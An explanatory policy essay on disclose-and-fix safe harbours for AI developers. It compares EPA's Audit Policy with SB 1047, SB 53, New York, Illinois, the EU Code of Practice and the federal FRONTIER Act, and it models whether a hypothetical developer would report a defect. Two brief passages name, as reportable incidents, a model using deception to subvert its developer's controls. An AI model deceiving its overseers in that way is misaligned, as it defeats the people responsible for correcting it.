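# Disclose-and-fix safe harbours for AI developers: cure periods, renewal, restarted clocks and criminal exposure

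## What a disclose-and-fix safe harbour is

A disclose-and-fix safe harbour is a rule that withholds or reduces penalties for a safety defect if the responsible company reports the defect to a regulator and repairs it within a set time. A company usually learns of its own failures before anyone else, and a regulator with limited staff will find only some of them by inspection. So the regulator gives up part of a penalty it might never have collected, and in return learns of the danger early. US environmental regulators have offered this kind of bargain since the 1990s. AI law has very few such rules, so most of the evidence on how they work comes from older industries.

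### Developer D on day 0

A hypothetical developer, D, has a model in public use. On day 0 an employee finds that the model breaks a binding safety requirement. D does not know the cause. An output filter might solve the problem within days, or D might have to retrain the model, which could take months. D has to decide whom to tell and when, and whether to leave the model running in the meantime.

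The requirement that D broke may be one that D wrote itself, rather than one in the text of a statute. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, requires each large developer to publish a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, explains that the commitments in that framework bind the developer, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Day 0 will often be less clear in practice than in this example. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated the California law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that its extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, and that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. A developer in that position can argue for months that it has nothing to report.

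The general word for D's problem is nonconformity: the failure of a system or a developer to meet a requirement set by law, by a standard or by the developer's own binding safety framework. The word comes from quality management, where auditors check a product or an organisation against written requirements, a practice known as conformity assessment. The 2015 edition of the vocabulary standard ISO 9000 defined it as the "non-fulfilment of a requirement", according to qms-best.pages.dev's *Nonconformity*, a glossary entry. CertBetter's *What Is Nonconformity in ISO Standards?* lists where the requirement may come from: the standard, the firm's own procedures, a legal obligation or a customer's specification. (A new edition, ISO's *Quality management* (2026), replaced the 2015 one in May 2026 and modified some definitions.)

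The breadth of "nonconformity" is useful here because D's model could do everything its customers want and still be a nonconformity. "Defect" is a narrower term in the quality vocabulary. The glossary of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines it as a failure to meet a requirement tied to an intended or specified use. Legal writers often use "defect" for both.

"Disclose-and-fix" is a description, not a statutory term. The nearest official phrase is probably "voluntarily discover and fix violations", which the US Environmental Protection Agency uses to describe what its own scheme's incentives encourage (EPA, 2021). Relevant statutes are easier to find by searching for "self-disclosure", "right to cure" or "affirmative defense".

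### The parts of a clause

This kind of clause has six parts: a trigger, a report, a cure period, interim measures, exclusions and a benefit. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), which lawyers call the Audit Policy, is the fullest model for these parts. Suppose an AI regulator copied its terms and applied them to D.

The trigger is the event that starts a clock. It could be suspicion, confirmation, the report or a notice from the regulator. EPA chose something close to suspicion. Its clock starts when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has occurred or may have occurred. The test is what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, not what the employee actually thought. D's clock therefore starts when the tester sees the failure, even if the tester tells no manager and D cannot explain the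 failure. A contractor working on D's premises who sees the failure may also start the clock. EPA advised firms in doubt to disclose and let the authorities decide.

D must then report in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law sets a shorter limit. D may well still be looking for the cause of the failure when the report is due.

The cure period is the time allowed for the repair, during which the regulator withholds penalties. EPA set it at 60 calendar days, also counted from discovery, so if D reports on day 21, it has 39 days left. If D needs longer, it must tell the agency in writing before day 60. Extra time on the same clock for the same defect is an extension, or a renewal if the regulator grants another full term.

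Quality managers distinguish a correction, which deals with the immediate effect of a failure, from a corrective action, which removes the cause so that the failure does not recur. For D, the output filter is a correction and retraining is probably the corrective action. The filter might be ready on day 10 and the retrained model on day 150. If the clause requires only a "repair", D and the regulator can disagree about whether D finished early or missed the deadline by three months. Under EPA's policy, a firm must both correct the violation within the 60 days and agree in writing to take steps to prevent a recurrence, but the policy sets no deadline for those steps.

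Interim measures limit the danger during the repair. D could restrict the model to some customers, switch off one function or suspend the model altogether. None of EPA's nine conditions specifically covers interim measures, although the agency kept the power to order a correction in under 60 days where that is feasible and necessary to protect the public. A regulator copying the policy for AI would probably want a more explicit rule, because D's customers would otherwise keep using the faulty model throughout the cure period.

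The exclusions decide who never gets in, and here EPA's list would give D some trouble.

- The firm must have found the violation voluntarily. If the law already obliged D to run the test that exposed the failure, D gets nothing. (This applies to the finding only. A firm that had a legal duty to report what it found can still qualify.)
- The firm must have found and disclosed the violation before the government or an outsider raised it. An inspection, a whistleblower's report or even a letter from a citizens' group to the agency can close the door. A D that waits until day 21 because the rules allow it is taking a risk on every one of those days.
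- The same or a closely related violation must not have occurred at the same facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the firm's facilities in the past five.
- The violation must not have caused serious actual harm, or have been one that may have presented an imminent and substantial danger to health or the environment. Nor may it breach an existing order or settlement.

The exclusion for dangerous violations could shut out most of the AI failures people worry about, depending on how strictly a regulator reads it. EPA wrote in 2000 that it had not yet used the clause to refuse anyone.

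EPA divides a civil penalty into the firm's economic gain from breaking the rule and a punitive part on top, which it calls the gravity-based penalty. A firm that meets all nine conditions owes no gravity-based penalty. A firm that meets all but the first, which requires finding the violation through an audit or a compliance system, gets 75% off that penalty. In either case, EPA may still collect the economic gain so that firms don't profit from complying late.

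Suppose D faces a penalty of $1 million, of which $300,000 is what D gained by launching before its safeguard worked. If D's own audit programme found the failure, EPA would waive the other $700,000 under its formula, and D would owe at most $300,000. If an engineer found the failure by chance, D would also owe a quarter of the $700,000, for a total of $475,000.

### Immunity, affirmative defence, reduced penalty

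Lawyers use "safe harbour" for benefits of quite different strength, and D would plan differently under each.

Under an immunity, the regulator cannot penalise D at all once D has met the conditions. Some US states passed such laws for firms that audit themselves. EPA firmly opposed them, arguing that they stop a state from obtaining a penalty that fits the seriousness of the violation.

An affirmative defence leaves the regulator free to bring the case and puts the burden of proof on D. For example, *Affirmative defenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, covers violations of health-data requirements. The government may not fine a firm that establishes that the violation was not due to willful neglect and that the firm corrected it within 30 days, or within a longer period that the regulator thinks appropriate. The 30 days run from the date when the firm knew of the violation or, with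 reasonable diligence, would have known. D might therefore have to argue about whether its clock started before day 0, at some earlier test whose results nobody read properly. The health rule also contains no duty to report, so it lacks the disclosure half of a disclose-and-fix safe harbour.

With a reduced penalty, the conduct is still a violation, but the violator pays less. EPA's policy is of this type, at least where the reduction is 75%, and it is weaker than its precise numbers make it look. EPA issued it as guidance for settlements and kept the freedom to depart from it on the facts of a case. EPA also stated that the policy creates no rights enforceable in court against the United States, so D could not sue on the policy if EPA went back on the bargain.

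### Five devices that look similar

With a right to cure after a regulator's notice, the regulator moves first. Virginia's data-protection statute, in the Code of Virginia's *Enforcement; civil penalty; expenses*, requires the Attorney General to give a firm 30 days' written notice before suing. If the firm cures the violation in that time and states in writing that it has done so and that no further violations will occur, "no action shall be initiated" (text from FindLaw). This protection is close to an immunity, but it would give D no reason to come forward, since D would still get the 30 days if the Attorney General found the violation.

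A safe harbour for following a standard depends on what D did before day 0. It usually protects a firm that built its product to an accepted standard, even if the product then fails. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that the US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023 recommended safe harbours to go with new liability rules for software. Some commenters to the agency doubted that any safe harbour was appropriate for AI companies whose systems had done harm. Under a safe harbour based on standards, D gains nothing by confessing on day 1 if it ignored the standard, and may not need to confess if it followed it.

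Much of the discussion of "safe harbours" in AI concerns legal protection for outside researchers. The US Department of Justice has a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime statute, and CyberScoop reported that HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding software flaws, has drawn up a similar framework for people who study AI systems. Such protection seems to be needed, since *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for targeted safe harbours for researchers and auditors, provided they leave no gap in liability. These protections cover outsiders who find flaws and give D, the company those outsiders fear, no relief for its own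 nonconformity.

Under a bare duty to report, D must report because silence would be a second violation, but reporting does not reduce the penalty for the first. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury (CalMatters, 2025). The EU's AI Act also contains a reporting duty, though the Institute for Law & AI sees key limitations in it (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). A legislature can combine such a duty with a safe harbour by requiring D to report and also rewarding D for reporting promptly and repairing the fault.

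Leniency at the prosecutor's discretion comes closest to a disclose-and-fix safe harbour. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced a single policy for nearly all corporate crime. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, a company can expect the department to decline prosecution if it reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in good time, and there are no aggravating circumstances. Other companies that disclose may get a non-prosecution agreement or an outcome that the prosecutor chooses, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. The department requires the fix to be "timely" but sets no fixed deadline like EPA's 60 days.

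This kind of leniency differs only slightly from EPA's policy, since EPA also kept its discretion. But EPA's policy counts as a safe harbour because a firm can read the conditions, deadlines and percentages in advance and work out roughly how EPA would treat it.

### Two ways for the bargain to fail

Suppose D reported on time, but on day 55 it finds another way of producing what looks like the same failure and files another report. If that report brings a restart, meaning a new full cure period triggered by a further filing, D has another 60 days. With six reports, each filed as the previous period ran out, D could keep selling the model for 360 days without paying a penalty, so a clock that restarts too easily lets developers delay fixes.

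The regulator therefore needs a same-defect test, a rule for deciding whether a later report concerns the defect already reported or a new one. But if the test is so strict that nothing ever counts as new, a D that honestly discovers a second defect on day 55 has only five days to repair it and would have been better off not looking.

The other difficulty is that the report creates criminal exposure, the risk that a prosecutor charges a company or a person for the defect, for hiding it, or for continuing after learning of it. The report records what D knew and from what date, and D will probably keep running the model after that date because the repair is not ready. Under its policy, EPA will generally not recommend that prosecutors charge a company that meets the conditions. Managers and employees have no such assurance, so the executive who signs D's report takes a personal risk to lower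 the company's fine. The Department of Justice may also prosecute regardless of what EPA recommends.

A legislature can reduce that risk with a use limit, which is a rule on who may use a report and for what, including whether it can be used as evidence against the person or company that made it. Without some limit, D's lawyers have a legitimate reason to advise against writing down the day 0 finding.

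## What AI laws and bills offer a developer who reports a defect

The laws written for the most capable AI models require developers to report certain incidents within days, and fine those that don't. They offer much less to a developer like D, which wants to know whether reporting and repairing a defect will reduce the penalty for it. A 2024 draft bill in California would have excused an honest mistake if the developer reported it and switched the model off, but legislators dropped that clause before they passed the bill. A federal bill of July 2026 would give developers a chance to cure, but only when the government is about to suspend or restrict their model.

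The table compares three state laws, the EU rules and two bills. The entries for the state laws and the EU rules follow METR's summary, updated in July 2026. The bills are SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Text | Status | What the developer must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | What reporting or repair earns |
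| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, drafts of April and June 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024, after legislators had removed the clause | A good-faith error in declaring a model free of hazardous capabilities | 30 days from the end of training | A civil penalty | Deemed compliance, if the model stays off until precautions are in place |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | Nothing that METR lists |
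| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Similar to California's | Nothing that METR lists |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Similar to California's | Nothing that METR lists |
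| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office can enforce the underlying AI Act since August 2026 | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Fines under the AI Act | Nothing that METR lists |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in a House committee | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | A chance to avoid an emergency order, or to have one lifted |

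### The clause California dropped

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the April 2024 draft, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after people modified it. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties or do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that made the determination certified its reasons under penalty of perjury and could then skip a long list of precautions.

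Developers had to make this judgement before the model existed, so some were bound to get it wrong. The draft therefore provided that a developer that made a good-faith error "shall be deemed to be in compliance with this subdivision" on two conditions. It had to report the error to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, within 30 days of completing the model's training. It also had to stop operating the model until it had taken the precautions it had skipped.

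This is a real disclose-and-fix safe harbour, but a narrow one. The deadline runs from the end of training, regardless of when the developer discovers the mistake. D could not have used the clause. Its model is already in public use on day 0, and if D finished training it four months earlier, the deadline passed about three months before anyone noticed the failure. Even a developer that found its mistake 31 days after training ended would have gained nothing under the clause by reporting it.

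The clause set no cure period and did not need one, because the model had to stay switched off until it was repaired. The developer bore the losses from any delay, and the public was not exposed to a faulty model. The switch-off requirement probably also explains the early deadline. Many developers would still be testing a model 30 days after training it, and switching off a model that has no customers involves little expense. D has customers who depend on its model, so it would have had to weigh the safe harbour against losing its business for as long as the repair took.

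The developer could leave the hazardous capability in the model, but had to take the precautions that the bill required for any model not declared safe. These included protecting the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run a copy) against theft, building a way to shut the model down completely, and writing and following a safety protocol. A regulator can check these steps fairly easily, but would have much more trouble checking a claim that a model has lost a dangerous ability.

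The benefit was stronger than EPA's discount, because the developer would count as having complied. But it covered only the subdivision on the determination, and the precautions were in a different subdivision. The draft did not specify whether the state could still penalise a developer for having trained the model without those precautions. It probably could not, since they applied only to models without a determination, but D's lawyers would have wanted the text to state that explicitly.

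The draft of 5 June 2024 kept the clause and its deadline, but by then the determination had become an optional "limited duty exemption". A developer claiming it had to give reasonable assurance, which the draft defined as less than certainty, that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then took up amendments that eliminated the exemption. The text that the Legislature passed at the end of August required every developer of a covered model to take precautions before training, and the good-faith clause no longer appears in that part of the bill. Legislators seem to have dropped the clause because there was no longer an exemption to claim by mistake, not because they rejected the idea of excusing honest errors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

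### Developers must report incidents, but seldom defects

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 without a comparable clause. Most of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report under it are accidents that have already happened. METR lists four kinds:

- death or injury from loss of control over a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
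- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls

Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that amendments had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm.

On day 0, D finds that its model breaks a safety requirement, but nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived D, so California probably does not require D to report the finding. If the requirement comes from D's own published framework, D has still broken the law and faces a fine of up to $1 million. D can stay silent and hope that nobody notices the defect, or report it voluntarily, for which METR's summary mentions no benefit. A narrow reporting duty spares the state office a flood of minor reports, but it also means that the office will hear about many dangers only after somebody has been hurt.

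Even a developer that must report an incident does not have to say whether it has fixed anything. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists the contents of the report: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements does not apply to statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. This protection depends on what the developer knew when it made the statement. The SB 1047 clause also required an honest developer to come forward and stop using the model.

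Adding a safe harbour to SB 53 might not attract many developers, because the fine is small. The amendments that narrowed the incidents also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The stricter duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of what they take in each year. If a court treated D's whole breach as a single violation, waiving three-quarters of the fine would save D at most $750,000. D might well lose more than that from a week of bad publicity after the report.

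The government may still learn of a defect that D does not report. An employee in California who has reasonable cause to believe that D has violated SB 53 can tell a government agency, and METR notes that the law protects that employee from retaliation. D must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks it sees in its internal use of its models.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble the California law, but give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit from January 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer followed its framework, record any material deviation and the reasons for it, and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If D's model still breaks the framework at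 the time of the audit, or D's files show that it did earlier, the public may learn of the failure even if D never disclosed it.

The EU pays more attention to repair. Its Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part on safety. According to METR, a first report is due within 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause and the corrective measures the developer has taken or recommends.

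If D's defect caused an incident of this kind and D needed 150 days to retrain the model, the AI Office would receive about five progress reports before the final one, and could tell from them whether the repair was advancing or stalling. But the schedule contains no cure period. METR describes no limit on how long the repair may take and no suspension of penalties during it.

### Daily fines under the federal bill

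The FRONTIER Act would create a single federal regime under the Department of Commerce, run largely by a new Under Secretary for AI Security. It defines a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. This section assumes D is very large, so that every duty applies.

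D would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred, so it could not wait until it had confirmed the cause. EPA's wording is slightly stricter, because it also starts the clock when a violation may have occurred. The bill lets a developer amend its report, so D could file what it knew on day 3 and add the cause later. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, D would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The sponsors shortened the deadline for ordinary reports between June and July. The earlier version, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, allowed 15 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

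The federal list of incidents is wider than California's. Loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does any unauthorised access to its weights. Deception by a model counts only outside "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", so D does not have to report as an incident any deception that its testers deliberately provoke. The exception makes sense because a developer that had to file a report after every successful test might run fewer tests. But it also means some of the earliest evidence of danger would reach the government only if D chose to send it, and the bill gives D no reason to do so.

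A large developer must comply with its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. In the earlier example, D had an output filter ready on day 10 and a retrained model on day 150. D's maximum penalty for that breach is about $10 million if the filter alone restores compliance with the framework, and about $150 million if only retraining does. Because the bill does not define when a violation ends, D's maximum penalty could differ by about $140 million depending on whether a correction is enough or a corrective action is required.

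Daily fines give D a strong reason to repair the model quickly, but no reason to tell anyone. If D fixed the model quietly in ten days, it would pay only if somebody found out. If D reported the defect on day 3, the fine would keep growing until the repair, and state attorneys general who had opted in to receive incident reports could also sue D for the money. The fine is a maximum, so the government could ask for less from a developer that came forward, but the bill offers no discount for doing so and lists no mitigating factors.

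### A month to answer an outside assessment

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary to judge whether the developer is reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The verifier must report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so if it finds D's defect first, D cannot tell the government before the verifier does.

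Suppose D receives the assessment on day 20 and it recommends corrective actions. D then has 14 days, until day 34, to tell the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do. The verifier has 7 days after that, until day 41 at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By day 50, 30 days after receiving the assessment, D must send the Under Secretary a report containing the main findings and the verifier's opinion.

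All these deadlines are for paperwork, though together they resemble a cure period. D can meet them by describing what it intends to do, even if it doesn't deliver the retrained model until day 150. The daily fine for breaking the framework continues throughout. If D misses a step or misrepresents something material in its report to the Under Secretary, it faces an additional fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no specific fine for failing to carry out the repair, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

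The bill uses repeated reporting to hold D to its plan. If the verifier concludes that something D told the Under Secretary is no longer accurate, the verifier must file a supplemental report within 7 days. D then has 7 days to respond to the verifier, and the verifier has 7 more days to give its opinion. D must file both the response and the opinion with the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to see whether D has implemented the recommendations. If D kept postponing its retraining, it would probably face repeated, documented rounds of this scrutiny.

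The bill has a rule that rewards a verifier for disclosing a defect. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified fail to reach the acceptable level of risk. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the failure in a report and recommended adequate corrective actions, and that the developer failed to implement them. A verifier that finds D's defect therefore has a strong reason to report it, but D has no equivalent reason to disclose it.

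Verifiers would also get broad immunity from lawsuits, unless the plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Brundage and colleagues say safe harbours for auditors must leave no gap in liability. This immunity seems hard to reconcile with that condition, because it covers property damage even when the verifier acted willfully.

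### A chance to cure before an emergency order

The FRONTIER Act uses the words "opportunity to cure" in its section on emergency orders. Under that section, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The danger must be on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident, which is far more harm than most defects would cause.

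The process begins with a provisional order, before which the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to cure the problem and to be heard. The bill does not state how long the developer gets. If the danger is too imminent to allow delay, the Secretary may issue the order at once with written reasons, but must then promptly offer the chance to cure while the order is in force. The order must describe a corrective action if one could remove the danger, but the Secretary need not have found one before acting, so the government could suspend a model that nobody yet knows how to repair.

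This is a right to cure after a regulator's notice, like the one in Virginia's data-protection statute, and D would have it whether or not it had reported the defect. It protects D less than Virginia's does. A successful cure should spare D the suspension, but the bill does not cancel the daily fines for having broken its framework.

If the Secretary suspends D's model, D has 10 days from service of the order to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. If each side uses all its time, the decision comes on day 40, and the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it "for one or more successive periods of not more than 90 days each". Each renewal requires a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk, based on the facts at that time.

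If D needs 150 days to retrain, the Secretary would have to renew the order once to keep the old model out of use until the new one is ready. D could not simply release the new model then, because unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any model that D makes by modifying the suspended one, and any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. D would have to apply to the Secretary to have the order lifted, and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, or once D has met the criteria stated in the order, and this is the only place in the bill where a completed repair gives the developer a definite legal right.

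The bill's renewal wording governs the government's power to restrict a model, but a legislature could adapt it for a safe harbour. D could then renew its cure period on the same terms, for a fixed number of days at a time and only on fresh evidence. The bill also contains a kind of same-defect test. The Secretary may not issue a second provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different from those behind the earlier order. The Secretary may also summarily reject D's repeat request to lift an order unless it rests in substantial part on new facts. Both rules are evidently meant to stop either side from using repeated filings to get around a time limit.

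Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The same section contains the bill's only criminal penalty. A person who willfully violates an order, or willfully directs or induces a violation, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to 10 years in prison, or both. The bill does not make it a crime to have a defective model or to fail to report one.

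### The gap between a fine and a shutdown

The federal bill thus lets the government fine companies daily for broken promises and suspend models in an emergency, but gives it few intermediate tools to encourage early repair. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but similarly argued that the government should have more ways to push companies to close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A disclose-and-fix safe harbour would be one way to do this, though Fathom did not ask for reduced penalties.

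The bill already contains most of the parts of a safe harbour: a standard for when a developer knows enough to report, a written plan for corrective action, and an outside verifier to judge that plan. Its fines are large enough to make a waiver attractive. A company with revenue of $5 billion over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a daily fine of $1 million would take more than a fifth of that. Congress could suspend the fine from the day D reports, for as long as the verifier confirms that D's plan is adequate and on schedule.

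EPA's conditions would need some adjustment first. This bill would require an audit every year and an assessment every six months. A safe harbour copied from EPA's would exclude defects found in those compulsory checks and cover only those D found on its own between them. That may be the right result, since the government would learn of the excluded defects anyway. But to be covered, D would have to report a defect before the next scheduled assessment, which might be only weeks away.

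There is also a case against giving D any such protection. D writes its own framework, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would set, and can avoid some violations by promising less. If D could also break its remaining promises without penalty, the framework might constrain it very little. The verifier that confirmed D's progress would also be a company D had hired. The bill addresses that problem with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat to the verifier's licence, but nobody has tested either with a client that has billions of dollars at stake.

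If the bill passes, state legislatures will probably lose their chance to experiment, because it would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over incident reporting, transparency or audits. Lawyers could argue about whether "new" covers laws already in force. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expects federal rules to replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

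Passage of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in its present form looks doubtful. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that Congress could combine the bill with others for a floor vote in December. Republicans then lost the House in the midterm elections. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair Energy and Commerce from January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). If Congress has not passed the bill by then, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

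## Why a developer would report, and what the environmental record shows

The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer for each day that its model violates the developer's own framework, with no reduction for self-reporting. Whether a reduction would persuade a developer to report depends on what it expects to happen if it stays silent. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, built the basic economic model of that choice. EPA's Audit Policy, which has run since the 1990s, is the best evidence of how real firms make it.

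### The price of a confession

In the model, a regulator examines firms at random. Suppose it examines 20% of them each year, and any violator it examines pays a $100 million penalty. A violator that stays silent then pays $20 million on average. A firm that confesses pays a smaller penalty for certain, and the regulator does not examine it. If the firm cares only about average cost, it will confess whenever the smaller penalty is $20 million or less.

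Kaplow and Shavell showed that a discount for confessing need not encourage violations, provided that the penalty for reporters equals the expected penalty for silence. A firm deciding whether to break a rule compares its gain with the penalty it expects to pay. If that is $20 million whether or not it later confesses, the discount doesn't change which firms break the rule. But if the regulator charged reporters only $5 million, firms that stood to gain between $5 million and $20 million would start breaking it too.

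The regulator saves money because it no longer has to examine the firms that confess. For example, if 100 of 1,000 firms have broken the rule and the regulator examines a fifth of all firms at $1 million each, it examines 200 firms. If all 100 rule-breakers confess, it examines a fifth of the remaining 900, or 180, and saves $20 million. It can't stop examining firms, since none would then have a reason to confess.

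Those savings shrink once the regulator has to process the reports, because it collects payments from all 100 violators instead of the 20 it would have caught. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the scheme saves money at a 20% detection rate only if an examination costs more than four times as much as collecting a payment.

If examiners miss a quarter of real violations, the chance that a silent violator pays falls from 20% to 15%, and the penalty for violators who report has to fall to $15 million to keep reporting worthwhile. Examiners of AI models would probably miss many violations, since OpenAI conceded it had no definitive way to measure one of the properties its own safeguards depended on.

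Some violators don't confess, although in the model all of them do. Kaplow and Shavell offered three explanations. The discount for confessing may be too small. Some firms underestimate the risk of staying silent, or don't know that they have broken a rule. Others know that they are much less likely than average to be caught. Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts were often modest in practice, and that larger ones would bring in more reports.

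### D's sums

Suppose D faces a penalty of $100 million, equal to 100 days of the maximum daily fine in the FRONTIER Act. The repair costs $8 million, and if D stays silent, it pays for the repair only if the government finds the defect. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost of silence is 0.2 × $108 million, or $21.6 million. If D reports, it must pay for the repair, so it will report only if the reduced penalty and its other reporting costs total less than $13.6 million.

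That limit is very sensitive to the chance of detection.

| Chance that the government finds the defect | Expected cost of silence | Most that D would pay in penalty and other reporting costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $5.4 million | Nothing: D stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole penalty |
| 10% | $10.8 million | $2.8 million |
| 20% | $21.6 million | $13.6 million |
| 40% | $43.2 million | $35.2 million |
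| 60% | $64.8 million | $56.8 million |

On the same assumptions, D would expect to save money by staying silent in California. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so silence about a single violation would carry a 20% chance of paying $9 million for the fine and the repair, an expected cost of $1.8 million. Reporting would cost $8 million for the repair even if the fine were waived completely. With these repair costs and this chance of detection, a complete waiver gives D a financial reason to report only if the original penalty is above $32 million.

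Lawsuits make reporting even less attractive. D must pay customers who sue over the defect whether D or the government reveals it, but reporting makes the lawsuits certain, while they have only a one-in-five chance of happening if D stays silent. Each extra $1 million of expected damages therefore lowers the penalty D would accept by $800,000. If D expects to lose $10 million in court, it will report only for a penalty below $5.6 million. At $17 million, it won't report even if there is no penalty, which is one reason legislators consider limits on who may use a report.

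D's third option is to repair the model and tell nobody. Suppose a quiet repair cuts the chance that anyone discovers the past breach to 5%. D then expects to pay $8 million for the repair and $5 million in penalties, a total of $13 million. That is much better for D than leaving the defect alone, so a safe harbour will now persuade D to report only if reporting adds less than $5 million to the cost of the repair. If D repairs the model quietly, its customers are safe, but the regulator learns nothing, and neither do other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

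The right discount also changes over time. When an authority knows of a harmful act and is looking for the culprit, Kaplow and Shavell would give a large reduction to someone who confesses before it has much evidence, and a small one to someone who confesses when it is close to identifying them. If an employee's complaint raised D's chance of detection from 20% to 60%, D would then be willing to pay up to $56.8 million to settle. A flat discount lets D wait to see whether that happens before disclosing. EPA removes most of the benefit of waiting by requiring a firm to disclose before the government or an outsider raises the problem.

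### The value of an early repair

Kaplow and Shavell's model treats the harm as already done, apart from a footnote on how early notice of a toxic spill may help limit the damage. D's defect, however, is still there and could still hurt someone. Robert Innes addressed this point in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999), arguing that a violator who reports cleans up for certain, while one who stays silent cleans up only if the authorities catch it.

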